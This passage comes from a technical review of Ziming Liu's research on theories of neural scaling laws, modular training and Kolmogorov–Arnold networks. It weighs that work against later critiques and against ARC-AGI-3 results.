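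They also looked for this structure in Pythia, a family of open language models. The loss on some tokens dropped at one model size, but on most tokens it fell at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that most tokens depend on several units, though they concede that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation. They then grouped 10,000 of the smallest model's predictions by the weight changes that would improve them. Many groups matched a recognizable skill, such as continuing a sequence of numbers. The slope of group size against rank was about −1.24. They had expected −1.08 and put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. This is weak support, because the expected slope came from a scaling exponent of 0.083, which was apparently calculated as if all of the loss were reducible. Chinchilla's exponent of 0.34 would imply a slope of −1.34, which fits just as well.

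*A Neural Scaling Law from Lottery Ticket Ensembling* (2023), from the same group, proposes a rival mechanism. A "lottery ticket" is a small subnetwork that happens to start with weights suited to the task. A wider network contains more of them, and averaging their outputs cancels some of their errors. The variance of an average of N independent estimates falls as 1/N, so a power law can arise on a single task, without any ranking of skills.

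### Falling dominoes

The Quantization Model treats skills as independent, but learning one can delay another. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Ziming Liu, Yizhou Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on two parity tasks, one ten times as common as the other. The rare task should have taken about ten times as long to learn, but it took only about twice as long. The network began to learn it quickly only after it had finished learning the common one. They call this the Domino effect and explain it with three models, each simpler than the one before.

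The Geometry model keeps the weights and the training algorithm. Each skill is a direction in the space of weights, the skill level sᵢ is the distance moved in that direction, and the loss is Σ pᵢ(1 − sᵢ)². Under plain gradient descent, the time to learn a rare skill grows as 1/p. Sign gradient descent uses only the sign of the gradient and so moves every weight by the same amount. Under it, a second skill takes about twice as long as the first, however rare it is. For example, if the common task pulls a weight up with strength 0.9 and the rare task pulls it down with strength 0.1, the sum is positive, so the weight moves up by a full step and the rare task has no effect. Once the network has learned the common task, that pull disappears and the rare task moves the weight by full steps. Adam, the usual algorithm, falls between plain and sign gradient descent.

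The Resource model drops the individual weights. Skills compete for a fixed capacity to learn, in proportion to their frequency and to uᵢ = 1 − sᵢ, the part still to be learned:

duᵢ/dt = −η pᵢuᵢ / (Σ pⱼuⱼ + N₀).

Here η is an effective learning rate and N₀, the only fitted constant, represents wasted capacity. The equation implies that, at any moment, uᵢ^(1/pᵢ) is the same for every skill. With frequencies of 0.9 and 0.1, a network that has learned 90% of the common skill has learned 23% of the rare one. With 0.99 and 0.01, it has learned only 2%. The Domino model is the extreme case, with no waste and each skill far more common than the next. The network then learns one skill at a time, and each takes the same amount of time.

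The time to learn n skills is then proportional to n, so the excess loss falls as a power law in training steps with exponent α, instead of the Quantization Model's α/(α+1). For α = 0.34, the Domino model predicts 0.34 and the Quantization Model 0.25. Chinchilla's original data exponent of 0.28 is closer to the Quantization Model's prediction, but a later reanalysis of the same runs gave 0.37, which favors the Domino model. The Domino model's main assumption fails when skill frequencies follow a power law, because the hundredth skill is hardly more common than the 101st. When Ziming Liu and colleagues trained small networks on 500 parity tasks, the best-performing versions of Adam gave exponents between the two predictions.

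In a simulation of the Geometry model with 1,000 skills, frequencies proportional to 1/k and fewer dimensions than skills, the loss fell with an exponent of about 0.34 as dimensions were added. This matches Chinchilla's parameter exponent, while the Quantization Model would give zero. The match could easily be luck, since it is between one simulation and one published number, but the simulation shows that crowding skills into too few dimensions can change the exponent.

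### Overlapping features

Yizhou Liu, a PhD student at MIT who works with Jeff Gore, led a study of this crowding that was a runner-up for best paper at the NeurIPS 2025 conference. Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, adapted a toy model from the AI company Anthropic. The input x is a list of n features, each of which is active with its own probability. The network compresses the list into m numbers, with m much smaller than n, and then tries to reconstruct it:

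h = Wᵀx, y = ReLU(Wh + b).

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each row of W is a vector that represents one feature. At most m vectors can all be at right angles to each other in m dimensions, so if a network represents more than m features, some of their vectors must overlap. This overlap is called superposition.

Yizhou Liu and colleagues used weight decay to control the amount of superposition. With ordinary weight decay, superposition was weak. The network represented mainly the most common features and dropped the rest, so the loss was the total frequency of the dropped features. This is the same calculation as in the Quantization Model, and it gives a power law only if the feature frequencies follow one.

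When the researchers reversed the weight decay so that it pushed every vector toward length 1, superposition was strong. The network represented all the features, and the loss came from interference between them, which depends on the squared overlap of their vectors. For random unit vectors in m dimensions, the average squared overlap is 1/m, or 0.01 in 100 dimensions. The loss fell roughly as 1/m whether the feature frequencies followed a power law, an exponential or a straight line. For very uneven power laws, with α above about 0.5, it fell faster, roughly as m^−2α. That formula fits the simulations, but the researchers did not derive when the loss should start falling faster.

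They then examined four families of language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia) with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. Treating each token as a feature, they found that the vectors in the output layer overlapped by roughly the predicted amount. The loss fell as a power of width, with an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, and the Chinchilla results implied 0.88 ± 0.06. The agreement is impressive for a toy model that contains no language, although both values are about two error bars below the predicted 1. A bigger weakness is that wider models are usually deeper too, so the fit can't show that width alone reduced the loss.

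In *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, Guo, Yizhou Liu and Gore (2026) found that the 1/m law fails when a network is too narrow. Even when all features are equally common, a narrow network represents some and ignores others. It represents all of them only above a critical width of roughly E ln(n/E), where n is the total number of features and E is the average number active at once. With 10,000 features and 50 active, this is about 265, up to a constant factor. Below the critical width the loss depends only weakly on width, and well above it the loss falls as 1/m. A theory of scaling ought to predict this kind of breakdown. But Yizhou Liu and Gore also wrote the earlier paper, and both papers study the same toy model. Applying the result to a language model would require estimating how many features are active at once.

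### Depth

In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, Yizhou Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) fitted about 200 Chinchilla data points with separate terms for width and depth. The exponent was 0.98 ± 0.08 for width, close to the superposition prediction, and 1.2 ± 0.3 for depth. They interpret the depth exponent as 1, though its wide error bar is also consistent with other values.

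The proposed explanation is averaging, as with lottery tickets, but across layers. In Pythia models, most of the middle layers change a token's representation by similar small amounts, which shrink roughly as 1/ℓ, where ℓ is the number of layers. Successive changes point in nearly unrelated directions. This is evidence against each layer adding a new level of abstraction, and against the layers being small steps along a smooth path. If each layer instead contributes an independent error of size 1/ℓ, the errors add up to about √ℓ × 1/ℓ = 1/√ℓ. The loss depends on the square of the error, so it falls as 1/ℓ. In toy experiments, the loss fell roughly as 1/ℓ³ after enough training when networks imitated a smooth process, but only roughly as 1/ℓ when they imitated a process with unrelated layers.

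The number of parameters N is roughly proportional to m²ℓ, where m is the width and ℓ is the depth. If width and depth grow in proportion, N grows as m³, so 1/m and 1/ℓ both scale as N^(−1/3). The exponent 1/3 is very close to Chinchilla's 0.34, and deriving it requires no assumption about how often skills are used.

The cause of the depth law is less certain than the arithmetic. *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (2026) attributes it to attention, which Yizhou Liu and colleagues had left out of their toy model. In one of the paper's checks, part of the error approached its limiting value with exponents between 0.977 and 0.994. An exponent near 1 is therefore not enough to identify the cause.

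### Training time and temperature

In their work on one-third time scaling, Yizhou Liu and colleagues derived another exponent of 1/3, for a different reason. Language models turn scores into probabilities with a function called softmax, which exponentiates the scores and divides by their total. To be nearly certain of the next token, a model needs large differences between scores. Let β be the typical size of these differences. When the correct probabilities are sharply peaked, the excess loss is about c/β, so its slope is about c/β² and the gradient becomes very weak as β grows. Gradient descent then gives

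dβ/dτ ∝ β^(−2), so β ∝ τ^(1/3) and L ∝ τ^(−1/3),

where τ is the sum of the learning rates over all steps. Eight times as much training halves the excess loss. The derivation holds while β is large but still far below its target value. The exponent in Ziming Liu's unigram experiment varied with the vocabulary, but the probabilities there were not sharply peaked.

Exponents measured from saved checkpoints of Pythia models were very close to 1/3, and OLMo, another open family, behaved similarly. In Pythia, the scores stopped growing partway through training while the loss kept falling at the same rate. Yizhou Liu and colleagues attribute the later progress to weights changing direction. They saw the same behavior in a toy model with weight decay, but they have no derivation for that case.

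The sum of the learning rates also matters in Ziming Liu, Yizhou Liu and colleagues (2025), *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training*. They picture the loss as a river at the bottom of a steep valley:

ℓ(x, y) = c(y) + ½a(y)x².

Training drifts slowly along the river, y, while bouncing quickly between the valley walls, x. It bounces because gradients computed from small samples of data are noisy. With learning rate η and noise σ, the bouncing adds ησ²/4 to the loss under plain gradient descent, regardless of the walls' steepness, a. The learning rate therefore acts as a temperature, since heat likewise gives every spring in a physical system the same average energy, however stiff it is. Entropy corresponds to −½ log a, up to a constant factor, so it is higher where the valley is wider. Noise pushes training toward wide stretches and can stop it from moving downstream.

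A high learning rate speeds up travel along the river, and a low one reduces the bouncing. It therefore makes sense to keep the rate high for most of training and lower it at the end. For walls of a single steepness a, the best way to lower it is

η_t = (η/2)/(1 + t/t_h), with t_h = 2/(aη).

If η = 0.1 and a = 2, the learning rate should drop to 0.05 at once, to 0.025 after 10 steps and to 0.0125 after 30. A simulation with these values confirmed that this was the best schedule of its type. But real networks have directions of very different steepness, so no single t_h suits every direction.

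The language-model test used GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), trained for 10,000 steps. As predicted, the final loss was a linear function of the final learning rate η_min, about 3.145 + 110η_min, except at very low rates. The best final rate was about 0.00005 rather than zero, because lowering the rate further within the same 1,000 steps cooled the network too fast. The entropic push was small, at least this early in training. Ziming Liu and colleagues leave tests on larger models to future work.

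### Data or architecture?

The Quantization Model and the superposition model mostly describe different regimes. If a network drops rare features, feature frequencies set the exponent. If it represents every feature by letting them overlap, the geometry of the overlaps sets it. The predictions for training time conflict more directly, because α/(α+1) depends on the data and 1/3 does not. A good test would be to train the same language model on texts with different skill frequencies and see whether the exponent changes. Yizhou Liu and colleagues tried a version of this on their toy model and still found 1/3 when the data had power-law structure. They also cite experiments by Barkeshli and colleagues in which scaling laws appeared without such structure, although that work does not explain the small time exponent.

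*Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (Brill, 2024) models data with percolation theory, which describes how clusters form as random links join points. The Quantization Model is a limiting case of Brill's model, with the same exponents. But Brill's model suggests that networks learn the units gradually and in parallel, which is hard to reconcile with a strict domino sequence.

Ziyin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Quadratic Forms*, derive a learning sequence without assuming separate skills. They prove that, while the weights are still small, many kinds of layer reduce to the same quadratic formula. Under certain conditions on the data, training then follows the equations that ecologists use for competing species, and patterns in the weights switch on one after another. Smaller initial weights lengthen the time between these switches. Many closely spaced switches merge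 into a smooth power law, so the same equations can produce both sudden and gradual learning. Unlike in the Geometry model, the sequence does not depend on a sign-based algorithm. The theory covers only training time, so it does not explain how loss depends on model size or the amount of data.

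## Networks designed to be readable: modular training and KANs

In the work on grokking and scaling, Liu and co-authors mostly studied ordinary networks and worked out after training what had happened. Liu has also tried changing the network, or how it trains, so that its structure is visible from the start. He calls this "active" interpretability, as opposed to the "passive" kind that analyzes ordinary networks.

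### Neurons with positions

The neurons in a layer of an ordinary network have no location. If two of them trade places and keep their connections, the network computes the same function, so nothing in training favors a tidy layout. In a brain, long connections cost energy, space and time. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, conjecture that this is why brains divide into modules, and they add a similar cost to training. Their method, brain-inspired modular training (BIMT), places the neurons on a plane with one row per layer and minimizes

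ℓ = ℓ_pred + λ Σ d|w|.

Here ℓ_pred is the usual loss, w is the weight of a connection, d is its length and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the tests on formulas, a connection straight up to the next row had length 0.1 and one across the full width had length 2.1, so the penalty for the same weight was 21 times as large on the longer connection.

Gradient descent can leave an important neuron far from the neurons it is strongly connected to. So every 200 training steps, BIMT swaps important neurons with others in the same layer wherever this reduces the penalty. A swap doesn't change the network's outputs.

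After training, most connections were too weak to see in a drawing of the network, and the rest often matched the structure of the task. A network trained to compute x₂² + sin(πx₄) and (x₁ + x₃)³, which share no inputs, split into two separate parts. In another network, which learned √((x₁ − x₂)² + (x₃ − x₄)²), the third hidden layer had one active neuron, which tracked the quantity under the square root.

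The drawings were harder to interpret on other tasks. A network for addition modulo 59 formed three modules, and removing any one cut accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. This doesn't fit well with Liu and colleagues' comparison to majority voting, because a majority should survive the loss of one voter. Each module seems instead to supply part of the answer, as each circle does in the Pizza algorithm. In a network trained on permutations of four objects, exactly nine embedding neurons stayed active, which matches the nine entries in a 3 × 3 matrix that can represent each permutation. The match is weaker than it looks, because the best linear map from those matrices to the embeddings left 56% of the embeddings' squared size unexplained.

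Accuracy stayed at 100% on three simple classification tasks and fell from 98.5% to 98.0% on the MNIST digits. Performance worsened more on formulas, where the increase in loss ranged from 28% to a factor of about eleven, though the loss was small to begin with.

In *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani (2024) tested whether BIMT helps an algorithm find circuits, the small sets of neurons behind a particular behavior. To find the circuit that detects closed loops, the algorithm runs an MNIST network on an 8 and on a 3, then copies one neuron's activity from the first run into the second. If the output moves toward the output for the 8, the neuron belongs to the circuit. The score below is the gap between the circuit's output and the full network's, so lower is better.

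| Training method | Gap, closed loops | Gap, straight lines | Search time, closed loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.94 ± 1.98 | 7.12 ± 1.59 | 95.4 s |
| Penalty on weight size only | 2.34 ± 0.49 | 1.38 ± 0.27 | 94.3 s |
| BIMT | 1.27 ± 0.18 | 1.33 ± 0.30 | 93.8 s |

Most of the improvement came from the plain penalty on weight size, which is much older than BIMT. Positions and swaps helped with loops but made no clear difference with lines. BIMT shortened the search by only about 2%, although Nainani describes it as significantly more efficient, and swapping raised the memory needed for training by about half. The test used a single small network and a single dataset, so it doesn't settle whether BIMT could make large language models more readable, as Liu and colleagues had asked.

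### Curves in place of weights

BIMT keeps the standard network and changes its training. The Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN) changes the network itself. In a multilayer perceptron (MLP), each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up with a constant, and passes the total through a fixed function σ. With one hidden layer, the network computes

f(x) = W₂σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂,

where W₁ and W₂ hold the weights and b₁ and b₂ the constants. Training never changes the shape of σ. If σ is ReLU, the network has to approximate every curve with straight pieces.

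In a KAN, every connection carries its own learned function of one variable, and the nodes only add. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *KAN*, took the design from a theorem that Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold proved in the 1950s. It states that any continuous function of n variables on a bounded domain can be written as

f(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σ_q Φ_q(Σ_p φ_{q,p}(x_p)),

with p running from 1 to n and q from 1 to 2n + 1. A function of two variables needs ten inner curves and five outer ones, and addition is the only step that combines variables.

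Machine-learning researchers had mostly dismissed the theorem because its curves can be jagged at every scale, which makes them impossible to learn. Federico Girosi and Tomaso Poggio called it irrelevant to neural networks in 1989. The theorem nevertheless inspired KANs, for which Liu and colleagues require smooth curves and allow any number of layers. They expect typical functions in science to be better behaved than the worst case. In slides for the ICLR 2025 conference, Liu, Wang and colleagues call this "naive" optimism and concede that a smooth representation may not exist, or that training may not find it, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that KANs work.

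Each curve is a spline, a chain of cubic pieces that join smoothly at the points of a grid:

spline(x) = Σ cᵢBᵢ(x).

Each Bᵢ is a fixed bump over a short stretch of x, and training sets its height cᵢ. A researcher can start with a coarse grid and refine it later without retraining from scratch, but too fine a grid leads to overfitting. Liu and colleagues expected a KAN with 15 curves and 1,000 training examples to perform best at about 67 grid intervals per curve, where the number of adjustable heights matches the number of examples. They found the best results at about 50.

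To make a KAN readable, they first train it with a penalty on the average size of each curve, plus an entropy term that favors a few large curves over many small ones. On data from exp(sin(πx) + y²), four of the five hidden nodes faded and an automatic step pruned them. The three remaining curves looked like a sine, a parabola and an exponential. The user replaced each with the matching formula in the form c·f(ax + b) + d, and further training set the constants a, b, c and d. The resulting formula was e^(1.0y² + 1.0 sin(3.14x)), which is correct.

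Liu's blog post *Philosophical thoughts on Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* shows by hand how a KAN can multiply, using Hooke's law for a spring, F = kx. The identity is

kx = ((k + x)² − k² − x²)/2.

It needs two hidden nodes. Take k = 3 and x = 4:

- The first node receives k and x unchanged and adds them: 3 + 4 = 7.
- The second node receives their squares: 9 + 16 = 25.
- The output adds half the square of the first node to minus half of the second: 24.5 − 12.5 = 12.

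If both numbers are positive, one hidden node is enough, because log 3 + log 4 = 2.485 and e^2.485 = 12.

Multiplication also shows how a KAN can be hard to read. The network in the 2024 paper learned the identity above, while the one in a follow-up, *KAN 2.0* (2024), learned ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4. Both are correct, but a scientist would see a few parabolas and have to recognize that they combine to give multiplication. *KAN 2.0* therefore adds nodes that multiply. It also adds a compiler that turns a known formula into a KAN, which researchers can then adjust with data. The paper calls the original idea of interpretability "somewhat narrow", since it meant little besides extracting formulas, and adds the easier goals of finding which inputs matter and which groups of inputs work together.

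Even then, the explanation can depend on the random seed. Two KANs with different seeds learned Einstein's formula for relativistic mass from the same data. One used the right combination of variables, and the other also used speed as a fraction of the speed of light, which is nearly as good a predictor at low speeds.

### The original claims

Liu and colleagues prove that if a function has a smooth representation of this kind, the error of a KAN with cubic splines can fall as N⁻⁴, where N is the number of parameters. Doubling N cuts the error sixteenfold, however many inputs there are. Ordinary splines of the same order give N^(−4/n) for n inputs, so with four inputs doubling N only halves the error. In one of their tests the error fell as about N⁻³, and they attribute the slower rate partly to large errors near the edges of the data. They left open whether anything similar would hold for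 language, where the scaling laws are much flatter.

KANs' strongest accuracy result was on the Poisson equation, a standard equation in physics. A KAN with about 100 parameters had a mean squared error of 10⁻⁷, compared with 10⁻⁵ for an MLP with about 10,000 parameters. Liu and colleagues note that the comparison may be unfair to MLPs, because the true solution was a short formula. KANs also beat MLPs of equal size on 15 special functions from mathematics and physics. On 27 equations from Richard Feynman's physics textbooks, KANs and MLPs did about equally well.

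They also tried KANs on a problem from knot theory, where Google DeepMind had used an MLP with about 300,000 parameters to predict a property called the signature from 17 others. The MLP was right 78.0% of the time, and a KAN with about 200 parameters was right 81.6% of the time. Soon after the preprint appeared, a group at Georgia Tech reached 80% with an MLP of only 60 parameters, a result Liu and colleagues added to their paper. DeepMind's network was therefore far larger than the task required, so the comparison with it is weak evidence for KANs. In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues used 200 KANs to search for relations among all 18 properties and found three, all already known.

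The physics example shows how much the user has to contribute. In one model of electrons in a disordered material, the boundary between states that spread out and states that stay put is αE + 2λ − 2 = 0. The KAN produced a seven-term formula that classified 99.0% of cases correctly. Dividing it by its αE coefficient and dropping the smaller terms gives αE + 2.14λ − 2.59 = 0. This has the right form, but someone who did not know the answer could easily round 2.59 to 3. Liu and colleagues present KANs as collaborators for scientists, and the example fits that description better than it fits automatic discovery.

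### Tests by others

KANs typically trained about ten times slower than MLPs with the same number of parameters. Liu and colleagues treated this mainly as an engineering problem, because graphics chips work best when many neurons share one function. But splines also need more arithmetic. The formulas in *KAN or MLP* (Yu, Yu and Wang, 2024) give a KAN connection at the smallest usual settings 9 parameters and about 204 operations, compared with 1 parameter and 2 operations for an MLP connection. *PowerMLP* (2024) likewise finds more than 20 operations per parameter for KANs and fewer than 2 for MLPs. Better code would not remove this extra arithmetic, though simpler curves might.

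Yu and colleagues compared KANs and MLPs at equal numbers of parameters and then at equal numbers of operations. MLPs did better on six of eight general machine-learning datasets, all eight image datasets and both audio datasets. KANs had the advantage only on formulas, where they did better on seven of eight tasks at equal parameters. At equal operations, they did better on two and worse on one, and the rest were about even.

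Yu and colleagues then gave MLPs spline functions at their neurons. These networks matched or beat KANs on all eight formulas, so the advantage came from the learnable curves, not from placing them on the connections. This seriously weakens the claim that KANs are more accurate by design, but the comparison didn't test their readability. The KANs may also have performed below their best, because Yu and colleagues used a different training algorithm from the original experiments and at most 20 grid intervals on the formulas, compared with up to 200 in the originals.

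The original claim that KANs resist forgetting held up less well. Liu and colleagues had taught a KAN five bumps on a line, one after another, and it kept the old ones while an MLP forgot them. This made sense because a spline changes only near the new data. But when Yu and colleagues taught networks the MNIST digits in three successive groups, every KAN ended up scoring 0% on the first two groups, while the MLPs kept between about 50% and 75%. The local changes that preserve what a KAN has learned about separate points on a line evidently don't do the same for images, whose pixel values overlap from one digit to the next.

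Recent comparisons are similarly mixed. *Is the Statistical Advantage Worth the Cost?* (2026) compares KANs with MLPs on 12 structured datasets. The KANs had about 16 times as many parameters and took over 30 seconds to train, while the MLPs rarely took five. The KANs also often needed more than 100 milliseconds to produce an answer, while the MLPs needed 3. In *Kolmogorov Arnold networks (KAN) for aerodynamic prediction* (2026), the best MLP was slightly but consistently more accurate than the best KAN. The KAN was much smaller and trained faster, so a KAN can be fast overall even though each of its connections is slow. The case for KANs is better on differential equations. *SW-KAN* (2026) describes work by Wang and colleagues in which KAN-based solvers were more accurate than MLP-based ones on a range of problems about solid materials, and improved faster during training.

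### Are KANs just MLPs?

Some critics object that KANs and MLPs have the same expressive power, since enough ReLU neurons can imitate any spline and a KAN can imitate any MLP. Yu and colleagues make the related point that a KAN layer is an ordinary layer that applies its curves before its weights. Liu replies in *Philosophical thoughts* that a human being and a cup are both made of atoms, yet nobody concludes that they are the same. In his view, expressive power is only the lowest level of description, while ease of training, generalization and readability are emergent properties that can differ between networks with the same expressive power.

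Liu is right that KANs could have an advantage over MLPs even if the two have equal expressive power, and the experiments on forgetting show that they behave differently. But whether KANs do have an advantage depends on comparisons between the two, and several of those favor MLPs.

Liu also argues that KANs suit science because science mostly explains a whole by its parts. An MLP has simple parts and complicated connections, so its abilities come from the whole. A KAN has complicated parts but should have few connections after pruning, so a scientist can study it one curve at a time. This works when pruning leaves only a few curves, as it did for exp(sin(πx) + y²). When many curves remain, a KAN is about as hard to understand as an MLP. Liu concedes that a design so well suited to science must have weaknesses elsewhere.

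### Structure against scale

In December 2025, Liu extended the argument from KANs to AI in general. The essay *Achieving AGI Intelligently* grants that scaling alone could produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities, if energy and data were unlimited. Because both are limited, Liu expects scaling to stall. Using structure requires less of both because structure allows compression, as when Kepler's ellipses replaced long tables of planetary positions.

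Liu sorts tasks by how far they can be compressed. "Physics-like" tasks reduce to formulas, "chemistry-like" tasks have clear structure but only approximate formulas, and "biology-like" tasks offer little beyond statistical regularities. Symbolic programs suit physics-like tasks, and ordinary neural networks suit biology-like ones. In Liu's account, "structuralist" models such as KANs would be good at all three. The comparisons by Yu and colleagues don't support this for KANs, which did worse than MLPs on images and sound, presumably among the less compressible tasks. The comparisons also weaken the argument about energy, because energy use depends more on operations than on parameters, and at equal operations KANs only roughly matched MLPs even on formulas.

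In the essay, Liu also distinguishes extrinsic structure, such as written-out reasoning and the software around AI agents, from intrinsic structure inside the model, and predicts that the next wave of progress will come from the intrinsic kind. He thinks the main obstacle is abstraction, the ability to compare and reuse structures, and admits he has no complete solution. One of his examples is ARC-AGI, a series of tests built around unfamiliar puzzles.

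By November 2026, AI systems had nearly perfect scores on the newest version, ARC-AGI-3, which puts the player into small games without explaining the rules or the goal. Jay (2026), in *清华姚期智团队新作*, an article for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, reports a score of 99.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra working inside a software framework. A team at Tsinghua led by Andrew Yao and Yang Yuan reached the same score with its Algebraic World Model. In this system, a language model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, plays a little, writes the apparent rules as code, generalizes them, and turns them into statements that a proof checker can verify. The system finished all 183 levels with 43% as many actions as the human baseline.

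These results count against the bet so far, because in both cases the added structure was outside the model. They are more consistent with Liu's view that structure matters. The Tsinghua team changed one level so that it allowed 18 moves when winning took 19. After eight attempts, Astra correctly concluded that 18 were too few but estimated that at least 22 were necessary. The Algebraic World Model, running on Claude Opus 5.5, needed two attempts to prove that 18 moves were not enough and 19 were. In 12 tests of this kind, Astra and Opus 5.5 on their own recognized an impossible level only five times, and four of those times they gave the wrong minimum. This is a small sample, but it suggests that a model can win these games without understanding the rules exactly.

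Liu never denied that scaled models could pass such tests, so the high scores don't refute his claim about efficiency. Jay gives no figures for energy or training data, and a system that makes fewer moves in a game may still use more computation to choose them. A fair test would be to train two models to the same score, one with built-in structure and one without, and compare the energy and data each required.
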